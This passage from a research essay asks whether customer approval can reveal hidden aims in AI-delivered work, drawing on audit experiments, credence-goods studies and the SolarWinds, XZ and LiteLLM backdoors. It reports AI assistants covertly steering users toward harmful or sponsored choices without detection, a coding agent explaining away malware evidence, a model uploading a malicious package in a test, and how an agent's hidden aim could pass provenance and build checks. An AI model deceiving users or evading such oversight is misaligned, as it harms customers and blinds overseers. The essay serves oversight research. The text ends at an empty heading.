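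Residents could, however, act on what the auditors told them. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2005), an earlier version of the study, estimates that audits cut missing expenditures by 31 percentage points where the village head faced an election within two years. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a subset of villages, but it fits the idea that officials feared what voters would do with the findings.

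Audits may also have shifted some of the corruption into giving jobs to relatives. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages, and relatives of the project's leader were 14 points more likely to. The average for everyone was 30%. The auditors did not check who was related to whom. Olken thinks favouritism is a more likely explanation than that committees feared an audit and hired relatives they trusted to work hard, because people with many other social ties did not gain jobs similarly and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid ones. He calls this evidence suggestive, not definitive.

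In other randomly chosen villages, Olken's team tried to strengthen the residents' own checks. It handed out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting on the accounts. In half of these villages, it attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations, and a member of the team read out a summary of the comments at the meeting. Some villages got both an audit and invitations. According to J-PAL, the number of non-elite people at a meeting rose from 16 to 29.

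The extra attendance had little effect on the total amount missing. Invitations alone cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, but had no measurable effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Olken thinks this difference had more to do with residents' motives than with what they knew, because their suspicions did not track missing wages. A man who learned that the committee had charged for his unpaid work could demand the money for himself. If he complained about thin gravel, he alone would risk offending the officials, while the whole village would share the benefit. The invitations also reduced missing wages less where more of the workers came from outside the village and so could not attend.

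The effect of the comment forms depended on who handed them out. When schools sent them home with children, missing expenditures fell by an estimated 5 to 9 percentage points, though not every method gave a statistically significant result. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, missing expenditures did not fall. These forms came back more favourable, even though more money was missing in those villages, probably because the heads had given them to people who already liked the project. An AI company that chose which customers to ask for feedback could get flattering results in the same way.

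In his 2006 paper, Olken found that audits clearly reduced missing expenditures. Their effect on residents' suspicions was much smaller and not statistically significant in most of his estimates, so asking residents whether the audits worked would have given him a misleading answer. The comment forms seem to have made residents more suspicious, although theft had not increased.

### Did audits discourage residents from checking?

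Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, went back to Olken's data and asked whether invitations had worked better in villages without a guaranteed audit. They combined the villages that got invitations alone with those that also got comment forms. Average missing expenditures were:

| | No invitations | Invitations through schools | Invitations through neighbourhood heads |
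|---|---|---|---|
| No guaranteed audit | 30.3% | 21.2% | 30.5% |
| Guaranteed audit | 19.2% | 20.1% | 18.2% |

Without an audit, invitations sent through schools were associated with almost as large a reduction as an audit, but they added nothing when an audit was certain. On these figures, recipients can be useful monitors if the builder does not choose who takes part. Gonzalez and colleagues found no evidence that this kind of monitoring led committees to hire more relatives. They estimate it was almost three times as cost-effective as audits, assuming it required nothing except residents' time.

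They think the audits made residents feel that their own efforts were unnecessary. In their model, a resident goes to a meeting if

s + r × v ≥ c

Here v is the value to her of a road built without theft, r is how much her attendance raises the chance of getting one, s is her satisfaction from taking part, and c is the cost to her of the evening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is $20, c is 50 cents and s is zero. If her attendance raises the chance by five percentage points, going is worth $1 to her, so she goes. If she expects auditors to catch the thieves anyway, her attendance might add only one point, which is worth 20 cents, so she stays at home.

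Some of the meeting records fit this account. Invitations raised the number of problems people brought up and made a serious response more likely, but only in villages without an audit. But audits did not reduce attendance by people from outside the elite, about 24 of whom came to an average meeting with or without an audit. Invitations drew somewhat fewer extra people in audited villages, but that difference could be due to chance. Invitations also made villagers more likely to discuss a corruption-related problem, by almost the same amount in both groups, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that audited villagers had stopped bothering about corruption.

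A simpler possibility is that audits and residents prevented much of the same theft, so residents could prevent little more once auditors were coming. Residents would then also have had fewer problems to raise, even if they were just as willing to raise them.

The basic finding is also fragile. Each cell of the table covers only about 80 villages. In the main analysis, the effects of invitations with and without an audit differ significantly only at the 10% level, and the difference stops being significant under several reasonable alternatives, such as including side projects like drainage channels and retaining walls. The result for schools may also be due largely to the comment forms, since Olken had found no clear effect from sending invitations alone through schools. Because every audit was certain, the experiment cannot show whether an occasional audit would discourage residents.

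Trials of community monitoring elsewhere have had mixed results. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Björkman and Svensson, who found that government services in Uganda improved when local people helped hold them to account. But Banerjee and colleagues (2010), who studied schools in India, and Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2019), who studied health care in Uganda, found little evidence that more community monitoring makes officials behave better. People can see whether a teacher or nurse has turned up, so these weak results probably aren't due only to people being unable to see the problem.

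### How far this applies to AI-delivered work

The villagers had several advantages over someone who receives work from an AI agent. There were many of them, they used the road, they knew the people who built it, and some had worked on it. They could also refuse to release the next instalment or vote the village head out. Yet their suspicions were only weakly related to how much money was missing. The guesthouse owner is on her own, did not watch the agent build her website, and has probably never commissioned one before. The site's code is as hard for her to judge as the depth of the gravel was for the villagers.

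In other ways, she is better placed than the villagers. She gets the whole benefit of checking her own site, whereas villagers could leave the checking to their neighbours. She also has no reason to fear that the agent will punish her for complaining, while villagers had to go on living alongside the officials they accused. The wage result suggests that recipients can be effective when they can recognise a problem and it costs them money directly, so she would probably object if the agent charged her card twice.

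The audits' success is harder to carry over to AI agents. The audits worked mainly as a threat to people who knew about them in advance and feared public embarrassment or losing an election. An AI agent may not respond to that threat. If it does, it may also pursue its side objective where the auditors don't check, as the committees seem to have done when they hired their relatives. Customers who know about the audits may also stop looking for problems themselves, and anyone who combines audits with sign-off should check whether this happens.

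## Repairs, taxi rides and AI advisers with an undisclosed interest

The Javanese villagers knew that they needed a road, but a driver whose mechanic tells her to replace the brakes may not know whether she needs new ones, even after she has paid and the car stops properly. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term credence goods for services like this, where the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether she needed what she bought. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017), a survey of experiments, gives health care, repairs, legal advice and fund management as examples. Much of what AI agents deliver is also a credence good, because people often delegate work that they could not have done or judged themselves.

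In these markets the seller's hidden aim is usually to earn more, often at the recipient's expense. She would mind if she knew, so her approval probably means she hasn't noticed the aim.

### What a satisfied customer could notice

In a 2006 paper, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer distinguished three ways of cheating such a buyer. A garage undertreats a car if it does too little to fix it, overtreats the car if it replaces parts that were fine, and overcharges if it bills for work it never did.

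The owner will normally notice undertreatment, because the car still does not run. But a repair can also fail after a few weeks, and Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that her own neglect could equally be to blame. Overtreatment and overcharging both leave her with a car that runs perfectly. She can sometimes catch overcharging by asking to see the old parts, but a determined cheat could show her parts from another car.

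The guesthouse owner would similarly object to a website that cannot take bookings. She would probably not object if the agent had put the site for her nine rooms on a hosting plan meant for a large hotel, because the site would load quickly.

Checking that the work succeeded still helps a lot. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a laboratory experiment with 936 participants in which sellers knew whether each buyer needed a cheap or an expensive service, and buyers did not. Participants achieved 18% of the possible gains from trade without any rules, and 84% when sellers had to provide a service good enough for the buyer's needs, a rule economists call liability. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), which puts AI experts into similar markets, describes liability as the only institution that reliably sustains them, though real markets enforce it imperfectly. A recipient who refuses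 to approve work that fails applies a similar rule. It protects her against undertreatment, but sellers can still overtreat and overcharge her.

### Taxis, computers and teeth

Economists have measured this kind of cheating by sending undercover customers who know what the seller should do. In *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013), five of them took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes in Athens. Three passengers at a time travelled the same route, a minute or two apart. One gave only the destination, in Greek. The second added, also in Greek, that he did not know the city, and the third said the same as the second in English.

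Each passenger carried a small GPS logger. *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), an early version of the study, explains that the recordings let the researchers measure detours and calculate the correct fare for the route taken. They chose taxis partly because a detour is hard to excuse. A mechanic who replaces a sound part may be overcautious or incompetent, but a longer route rarely helps the passenger.

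Drivers took detours about twice as long with passengers who admitted to not knowing the city as with locals. The detours cost less than a euro on average. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, drivers also overcharged 23% of the English speakers, who presumably did not know the Greek tariff, but only 6% of the Greek speakers. Overcharging added about €3 to the fare. Most drivers were honest even with foreigners they would never see again. But an ordinary tourist can't tell whether his driver was honest, because he has no GPS record, tariff calculation or companion in the next taxi to check against.

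*Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2016) reports a study of computer repairs. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter's survey, the researchers bought refurbished computers, tampered with one memory module in each so that the computer would not start, and took them to 61 shops in Austria. The computer displayed a clear error message, so a competent technician should have found the fault easily. At some shops the customer just asked for a bill, and at others he added that he needed it for an insurer. The average price was €70 without the mention of insurance and €129 with it.

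The researchers knew that each computer had only one fault, and their university's IT department inspected the machines afterwards. About a third of the price increase came from unnecessary repairs, which happened only when the customer mentioned insurance. The rest came from shops billing about half an hour of extra labour for a job that takes 10 to 15 minutes. An ordinary customer would have got a working computer and passed the bill to the insurer. Repair shops that the researchers surveyed mainly attributed the higher bills to insured customers caring less about the cost. An employee who approves an AI agent's work at the company's expense may care just as little about the cost.

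For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one patient with the same X-ray to 180 Swiss dentists. He had slight decay, confined to the enamel, that did not need a filling according to Swiss guidelines and four dentists who advised the researchers. Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended unnecessary treatment, at an average estimated cost of 535 Swiss francs. An ordinary patient would not have known that the treatment was unnecessary. If he had accepted a filling and the tooth had given him no trouble, he would probably have credited the dentist.

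The dental results are harder to attribute to deliberate cheating. The dentists recommended from one to six fillings and between them named 13 different teeth in their estimates, which suggests some of them were just bad at diagnosis. But dentists who could offer an earlier appointment were more likely to recommend unnecessary treatment, so a shortage of patients may have influenced their advice.

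None of these experiments gives a detection rate, because the customers were part of the test. They are better evidence for p, the share of deliveries in which the seller pursues a hidden aim. In the taxi and computer markets, p was higher when the customer seemed less able to recognise cheating or less likely to care about it. Overseers should therefore be especially wary of sign-offs from people who know little about the work or do not pay for it.

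### AI assistants with a hidden interest

Experiments with AI assistants have also measured what people noticed. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to discuss hypothetical decisions with an assistant. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that far exceeded the person's needs. One version of the assistant was meant to help. Another had secret instructions to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

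In financial decisions, participants switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative assistant. With the neutral assistant, the rate was 28% in the paper's results section and 36% in its abstract. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the rate was about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the neutral one.

The ratings showed much less sign of a problem. In financial decisions, 87% of participants rated the manipulative assistant without special tactics as helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In emotional decisions, the figures were 86% and 87%. If an overseer thought an assistant was equally likely to be neutral or manipulative in this way, and treated a "helpful" rating as a sign-off, one such rating would lower the probability of manipulation from 50% to 47% in financial decisions and barely change it in emotional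 ones.

In the financial decisions, 13% of participants mentioned, unprompted, signs of an ulterior motive in the manipulative assistant, and 29% did so when it also used the psychological tactics. Nobody said this about the neutral assistant. Each group had only about 40 people, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that an overseer would learn more from reading customers' comments than from counting their approvals. The tactics also seem to have made the assistant easier to catch without making it clearly better at changing people's decisions.

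Advertising inside an answer can improve its ratings. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers, based on what it had inferred about the user. The 179 participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. They generally noticed the products but did not necessarily recognise them as advertising. An overseer who relied on such ratings could conclude that the chatbot with the hidden interest was the better one.

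Werner, Soraperra and Calvano (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, also found that a chatbot can shift consumers' preferences unnoticed. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 e-book readers, who each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly picked a random fifth of the books to be sponsored. Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five leading AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

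Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score below is the average share of those answers that were correct, with a score of zero for anyone who reported no bias.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
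| Chat that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat that promoted them while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias when the chatbot openly promoted sponsored books, and 14.6% when it hid its intent. Most of those who reported bias could identify a promoted book, so the main difficulty was noticing the bias. We infer from the figures that about 10% also reported bias in the chat with neutral descriptions. If we use that as a rough false objection rate and again start from a 50% probability of promotion, a report of no bias would lower the probability to 46% for open promotion and 49% for hidden promotion. Even these small reductions overstate what sign-off would reveal, because Salvi and colleagues asked about bias directly, and a customer who clicks "approve" usually gets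 no such question.

The models' most effective methods also left little for a customer to notice. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the model added caveats about the alternatives or described them flatly. A customer could recognise this only if they knew that the other books deserved a better description.

People who used the chatbots were more satisfied than those who used the search page, but no more confident that the book suited them. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar instead of the book. Roughly a third kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, and most of those who had wanted the book still wanted it.

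That reaction is reasonable, since the sponsored books were chosen at random, which gives little reason to think they were worse than the others, and choosing a novel is not a serious risk. People might look harder at a pension recommendation. The experiment therefore shows how easily an assistant can steer people without their noticing, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would miss advice that did them real harm.

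It also does not show that chatbots commonly behave this way. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds that the major documented deployments keep ads in labelled units outside the answer. But a business that deploys a model can instruct it differently. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), an earlier study of 23 leading models found that most would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when such instructions gently nudged them towards it.

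### Reputation and second opinions

Approval might work better when many customers' ratings are combined, because a dishonest seller could lose its reputation. The best evidence comes from a later repair experiment, *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), in which Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took laptops with the same simple fault to 58 shops in Berlin. Shops with above-median online ratings charged €43.48 on average, while the others charged €59.52. The ratings depended mostly on friendliness and on whether repairs had worked, yet they still gave some indication of overcharging, which customers could not judge themselves.

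The difference was only just statistically significant. Shops with more positive ratings on the review site Yelp charged less if the site considered the reviews reliable, but more if it did not. Wanting repeat business may not make a seller treat a customer better. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe 91 undercover visits in which garages charged apparent repeat customers a lower diagnosis fee than people who said they were moving away, but were no less likely to recommend unnecessary repairs to the repeat customers.

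None of the AI experiments above tested reputation. The Berlin result may not carry over to AI, because a developer can train a chatbot to be friendly whatever other aims it has. In a repair shop, friendliness may be a better sign of how the owner treats customers generally.

Second opinions have a mixed record too. In the dental experiment, the patient told some dentists that he had sent his X-ray to an online service and was waiting for its diagnosis. This had no significant effect on how often they recommended unnecessary treatment. In the 2023 repair study, customers told some shops the diagnosis they had found online. A correct diagnosis did not lower the price, and a wrong one raised the average from €38 to €67, excluding one bill for €450.

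These results concern whether sellers behave better when customers seem informed. A second opinion can still expose bad advice. A patient who received one of the unnecessary recommendations and then visited another of the dentists, chosen at random, would have had about a 72% chance of hearing that he needed no treatment.

A second AI system is easy to ask, but it may have the same bias as the first, particularly if the same company made both. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, so their experiment cannot show how much a second opinion would have helped.

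### Removing or disclosing the interest

Separating diagnosis from repair removes the adviser's reason to recommend unnecessary work, even if the customer notices nothing. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a 2014 experiment by Lu in which some doctors were told that the patient would buy the prescribed drugs from them, and others that the patient would buy them elsewhere. Doctors who expected a share of the money prescribed insured patients drugs that cost 43% more than those they prescribed uninsured patients. Insurance did not affect what the other doctors prescribed.

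The book experiment is the closest comparison with AI assistants. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but had no instruction to promote them, it described them much like the others, and 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when it was instructed to promote them. Salvi and colleagues leave full separation of recommendation from promotion to future research. Such separation would also require someone to know about the interest. A company can stop paying its assistant's operator for referrals, but that would not remove an aim that arose in training without the company's knowledge.

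Users can also ask for the information in a form that makes steering harder. *Just Ask for a Table* tested short requests that users could add to a prompt. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by an average factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. But the tests involved no human users, who would have to know when to make the request. The method also may not work when the aim comes from training rather than from an operator's instructions.

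Researchers have tested disclosure more directly than any other remedy with people using AI assistants, and the results are discouraging. In the book experiment, the warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by less than six percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tang and colleagues found that 49% of participants noticed no ads even with a disclosure. The disclosure made people trust the chatbot less, so it may affect ratings more than it helps people identify the ads or choose better.

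Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that disclosure works only if customers have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. A customer may also never see the options that an agent rejected. They want US law to require the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents to act in users' interests, at least in sensitive areas such as health and finance. Under their proposal, companies would still have to disclose commercial ties, but could not materially harm users by steering them towards partners.

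This is a legal proposal, and nobody has tested whether it would reduce steering. Genasci Smith and colleagues do not expect customers alone to enforce it, because a customer who pays slightly too much is unlikely to discover why or to think it worth suing. They would also require companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. But a company can report only the steering it knows about, and customers who are happy with what they bought are unlikely to alert it.

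## SolarWinds and XZ Utils: compromised software that users had accepted

A garage repairs one car at a time, but a software company can send the same update to thousands of customers. If one of them publicly reports a problem, all the others benefit. An overseer might therefore learn more from the approval of so many recipients than from that of one driver or one patient.

Software supply-chain compromises are a hard test of this idea. In such an attack, an intruder adds a hidden function to a product before it reaches its users, either by breaking into the supplier's systems or by gaining a position in the project that makes it. The product still works as advertised, but it also serves the intruder, for instance through a backdoor, which is a hidden way into the computers that run it. A backdoor resembles a latent defect in purchasing law because a reasonable inspection would not find it.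 The supplier often does not know about it, so the hidden side objective is the intruder's.

### SolarWinds

The US firm SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and government offices use to monitor their computer networks. Between March and June 2020, it released Orion updates that contained a backdoor. In a filing that December, SolarWinds said it had written to about 33,000 customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed an affected version (quoted in Paganini, 2020, *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted*).

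The backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). A customer who tried the update for a few days before approving it would have seen Orion working normally.

FireEye, a security firm that used Orion itself, discovered the compromise. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that an alert in late November 2020 showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People often do this when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye asked the employee, who had not registered one. Over the following weeks, more than 100 staff worked almost around the clock to find out what the intruders had done. They tried nearly every other lead on how the intruders got in before they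 took apart the Orion software and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December, more than eight months after the first bad updates.

The alert about the phone came from something the intruders did after they got in, and was unrelated to how well Orion worked. If they had left FireEye alone, the company would have had no reason to examine a program that was working as expected.

Mandia said the other victims "had no idea" until the police or a business partner told them. Some of those victims had large security budgets. According to The Washington Times (2021), the attack compromised nine federal agencies and 100 companies, and Senator Mark Warner complained that neither the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity operation "or anyone else" had detected it before FireEye.

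Two customers did notice suspicious activity involving Orion. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, describes how the US Trustee Program, a government body, and the security company Palo Alto Networks separately reported it to SolarWinds in 2020. SolarWinds could not find the cause of either incident. It later said that it had investigated the first one with the customer and two outside security companies, and that only hindsight connected the incidents to the backdoor.

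Both customers noticed a suspicious trace of the backdoor and reported it to the company that could act, but the backdoor stayed in place. An objection helps only if the recipient can work out its cause. Two unexplained reports about the same product are a stronger warning than either alone.

### What the digital signature proved

SolarWinds had digitally signed the compromised updates. A supplier signs a file by running a calculation on it with a secret key. The customer's computer can then check that the file came from the holder of that key and has not changed since. This is a good defence against updates that are forged or altered on their way to the customer.

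The intruders had added the backdoor before SolarWinds signed the updates, so the signature check passed. It correctly showed that the updates came from SolarWinds and that nobody had altered them after signing. Customers also took the signature as assurance about the content, although it could not reveal anything added before signing.

### XZ Utils

Many versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free set of data-compression tools. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, ran the project for years. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack on it in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

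In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small improvements. In 2022, other accounts, which Cox thinks were probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to give up some control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". He also wrote that Jia Tan was helping him a lot. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. The release of 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

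Jia Tan's early contributions seem harmless even in retrospect, according to Cox, so Collin was right to accept them on their merits. But each one also made it more reasonable to give Jia Tan more power. A long record of good work is much stronger evidence of someone's competence than of their intentions, because a patient attacker has reason to build the same record. The same caution applies to an AI agent that gets access to more of a company's systems because customers approved its earlier work.

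Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor while using a pre-release version of Debian Linux. In Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, he explains that remote logins were using a lot of processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors was giving unexpected warnings. He timed a login attempt that was bound to fail, which took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. He traced the delay to XZ, at first believing that only Debian's copy was affected, and published a warning on 29 March. By then the bad versions had reached few finished Linux releases.

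Freund pointed out that he was not a security researcher, but most people would not notice a half-second delay or know how to trace it. He could also compare the new version with an older one that behaved differently.

Users of Red Hat's versions of Linux had seen memory errors caused by the backdoor before him, starting on 4 March. Jia Tan, who was responsible for fixing errors in XZ, published a supposed fix four days later. Cox calls it a misdirection, "but an effective one". Users of another Linux version, Gentoo, had reported crashes on the day of the bad release, but those seem to have come from an ordinary bug. Users could not easily tell a symptom of the backdoor from any other fault in new software, and the supplier had a believable explanation for it.

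### LiteLLM

A more recent attack, on LiteLLM, ended much sooner. LiteLLM is a free software library that lets a program use AI models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded malicious versions to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. These versions stole passwords and other credentials from the computers that installed them.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) is an account by the engineer who reported the attack. One malicious version was uploaded at 10:52. Six minutes later the engineer's laptop downloaded it automatically, because another program depended on LiteLLM. The laptop was soon running about 11,000 processes and became unusable, and the engineer forced it to restart at 11:09. The company's first public warning, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, attributes the crash to a bug in the malware, so the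 engineer would have had nothing to notice if the attackers had not made that mistake.

The engineer then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find out what had happened. It first answered that the processes were not malware and that it had probably started them itself. The engineer kept asking, and by 11:40 Claude Code had found the malicious file. The engineer emailed PyPI at 11:58.

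According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and blocked the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. The engineer's email came slightly less than 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload of the version on the laptop, perhaps because PyPI measured from the upload of a different version.

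FutureSearch argues that developers without security training can now raise the alarm much faster with AI's help. This case supports that, since the engineer went from a frozen laptop to a confirmed attack within an hour. But the agent explained the evidence away more than once, and a less persistent engineer would have accepted its explanation and stopped investigating.

| | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | LiteLLM |
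|---|---|---|---|
| Who found it | FireEye, a customer | Andres Freund, a user | An engineer at a company that used it |
| First sign | A second phone on an employee's account | Logins half a second slower | A frozen laptop |
| Time from release to discovery | More than eight months | 33 days | Less than an hour |
| Reach | Up to 18,000 customers | Mostly pre-release systems | Over 119,000 downloads |

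A recipient found the hidden function in all three cases, which counts in favour of relying on recipients. But none of them found it by checking the software when it arrived. They all accepted it and investigated later because something else went wrong. Recipients found the hidden function sooner when the attackers' mistake was more conspicuous. As with the purchasing disputes, these cases all ended in discovery, so they cannot show how often users never find a backdoor.

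Specialists can be about as quick as users. In a related attack on another Python package, telnyx, PyPI received its first report after 1 hour and 45 minutes. Reports from people PyPI already trusted triggered an automatic block just under two hours later.

### The argument for many recipients

The formula for repeated tests of a radio also applies to users. If each of N users independently has a small chance q of noticing a hidden function, the chance that at least one of them does is

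1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If q, the chance that any one recipient discovers the compromise, were 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), the chance of at least one discovery would be 0.01% with one recipient and about 83% with 18,000, the number in SolarWinds' first estimate. Nobody has to be especially observant, and one discovery is enough to warn everybody. FireEye published ways to detect the Orion backdoor the day after it told SolarWinds, so customers who had noticed nothing could check their own systems.

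The LiteLLM attack offers a rough comparison for q. It drew 13 reports from 119,000 downloads, or about one per 9,000, which is close to the invented figure, but the match is mostly luck. One company's automated systems may account for many of the downloads, and some of the 13 people may have reported the package only after reading the engineer's public warning. The malware also crashed computers, which a careful attacker would avoid.

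If the calculation is right, silence from many users is fairly strong evidence that a product has no hidden function. If the chance of a hidden function starts at 1%, and we ignore false alarms, silence from 18,000 independent users would cut it to about 0.17%. A single approval would barely change it.

### How far users are independent

Far more people can receive a compromised product than have anything to notice. In a May 2021 filing, reprinted in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), SolarWinds explained that its figure of 18,000 was a count of downloads. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the intruders. SolarWinds estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers. The company had an interest in a low number, but it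 said that US government estimates agreed. With 100 customers and the same q, the chance that someone notices falls from 83% to 1%.

The discovery depended on who those customers were. FireEye's business is investigating intrusions, so it was far more likely to notice than most customers. One customer with a 50% chance of noticing adds as much to the overall chance of discovery as about 6,900 customers with a 1 in 10,000 chance each. An intruder who can choose victims should therefore avoid the few who are good at detecting intrusions. The SolarWinds intruders instead targeted FireEye.

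Users may also share a blind spot. Let b be the probability that a hidden function leaves nothing that any user could notice. To keep each user's average chance at q, the chance must be q/(1 − b) when there is something to notice. The chance that someone finds the function is then

(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − q/(1 − b))ᴺ]

With q at 1 in 10,000 and 18,000 users, this gives:

| Probability that no user could notice (b) | Chance that at least one user notices |
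|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 90% | 10% |

The average user is equally observant in every row, but users now tend to notice a compromise together or miss it together. In the last row, if none of the 18,000 users reported a problem, a 1% suspicion that the software was compromised would fall only to about 0.9%.

The value of q may depend on N. Someone who installs a program with thousands of other users may reasonably assume that one of them has checked it. If everyone assumes this, each additional user makes the others slightly less careful. The villagers in Olken's study had similar reasons to leave the checking to others. There is no measurement of this effect in the three software cases, but it would make the simple formula overestimate the chance of detection for popular products.

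### AI work for one client

The guesthouse owner is the only recipient of her website, so no other recipient can notice a hidden function that she misses. On the invented figures, her own chance of noticing one is 0.01%. She also has no earlier version to compare the site with, so if her booking page takes 0.8 seconds to load, she can't tell that it could take 0.3.

However, the agent that built her site has many other clients. If it pursues the same hidden aim in its work for 18,000 of them, they are in some ways like Orion's customers, and one discovery could expose the aim in all of that work. This is probably the best argument for collecting sign-offs and complaints about an AI system in one place.

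The argument is weaker for AI-delivered work than for ordinary software. Orion's customers all had the same file, so FireEye could tell each of them exactly what to look for. An agent writes different code for each client, so a warning about one website may not help anyone examine another. The agent might also pursue its aim only occasionally. If it does so for one client in a thousand, only 18 of the 18,000 have anything to find, and the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 0.2%. Some aims, such as steering card payments, may be visible only to an overseer who compares work across clients.

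AI agents can also carry out this kind of attack. Anthropic has disclosed that one of its Claude models uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test.

### Waiting, rebuilding and tracing

Defenders no longer rely only on users who happen to notice something. The simplest additional defense is to wait before installing new versions. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that blocks any version less than, say, three days old. Three days would have been more than enough for LiteLLM but would not have helped against XZ or SolarWinds. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them, and it works only if somebody examines new versions in the meantime. Security researchers can scan a package without relying on it, but if every ordinary user waited, no user's laptop would freeze in the first hour and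 alert people to the malware.

Reproducible builds allow a more direct check. A build turns human-readable source code into the program that users install. It is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source, with the same tools and settings, gets an identical file. Outsiders can then rebuild the program and compare their file with the supplier's. If the two differ, something in the supplier's version did not come from the source.

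This would have been a good test of Orion, because the backdoor was in the finished updates but not in SolarWinds' stored source code. SolarWinds has since adopted a private version of the test. According to its May 2021 filing, it builds its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and compares the results, so an intruder would have to alter all three in the same way to avoid detection. Customers still have to trust SolarWinds to make the comparison, whereas anyone can check free software this way.

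XZ is a harder case. Freund found that one part of the backdoor was in the released package but not in the public source, so comparing the two would have revealed a difference. But release packages often contain extra files for good reasons, and most of the malicious material was in the public source. A reproducible build proves that a program matches its source code, but somebody still has to read the source, and Jia Tan was one of the maintainers users trusted to do that. One of Jia Tan's first contributions to XZ appeared to fix a problem with reproducible builds.

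A provenance record is a signed statement of which project and which automatic process produced a file. PyPI offers these records so that users can see when a release did not come through the project's usual process. In the March attack on LiteLLM, the project's code repository had no release matching the malicious version. The FutureSearch engineer noticed this mismatch, but only after finding the malware. A missing provenance record is useful if someone checks for it or if software refuses to install a package without one.

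An intruder who takes over the usual publishing process can release a malicious package with a valid provenance record. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK traced one attack to a compromised package with valid provenance on npm, the main repository for JavaScript software. An approval step also gives no protection when the attacker can act as the approver. LiteLLM had moved to PyPI's more secure publishing system after the March attack, but *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October hackers used stolen access tokens both to submit new malicious packages and to approve them.

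For work by AI agents, provenance could confirm that the agent the guesthouse owner hired built her website, and a reproducible build could confirm that the site matches the agent's code. That would rule out tampering by a third party. But if the agent was pursuing a hidden aim of its own, both checks would still pass, because the agent wrote the source code.

### Component lists and supplier attestations

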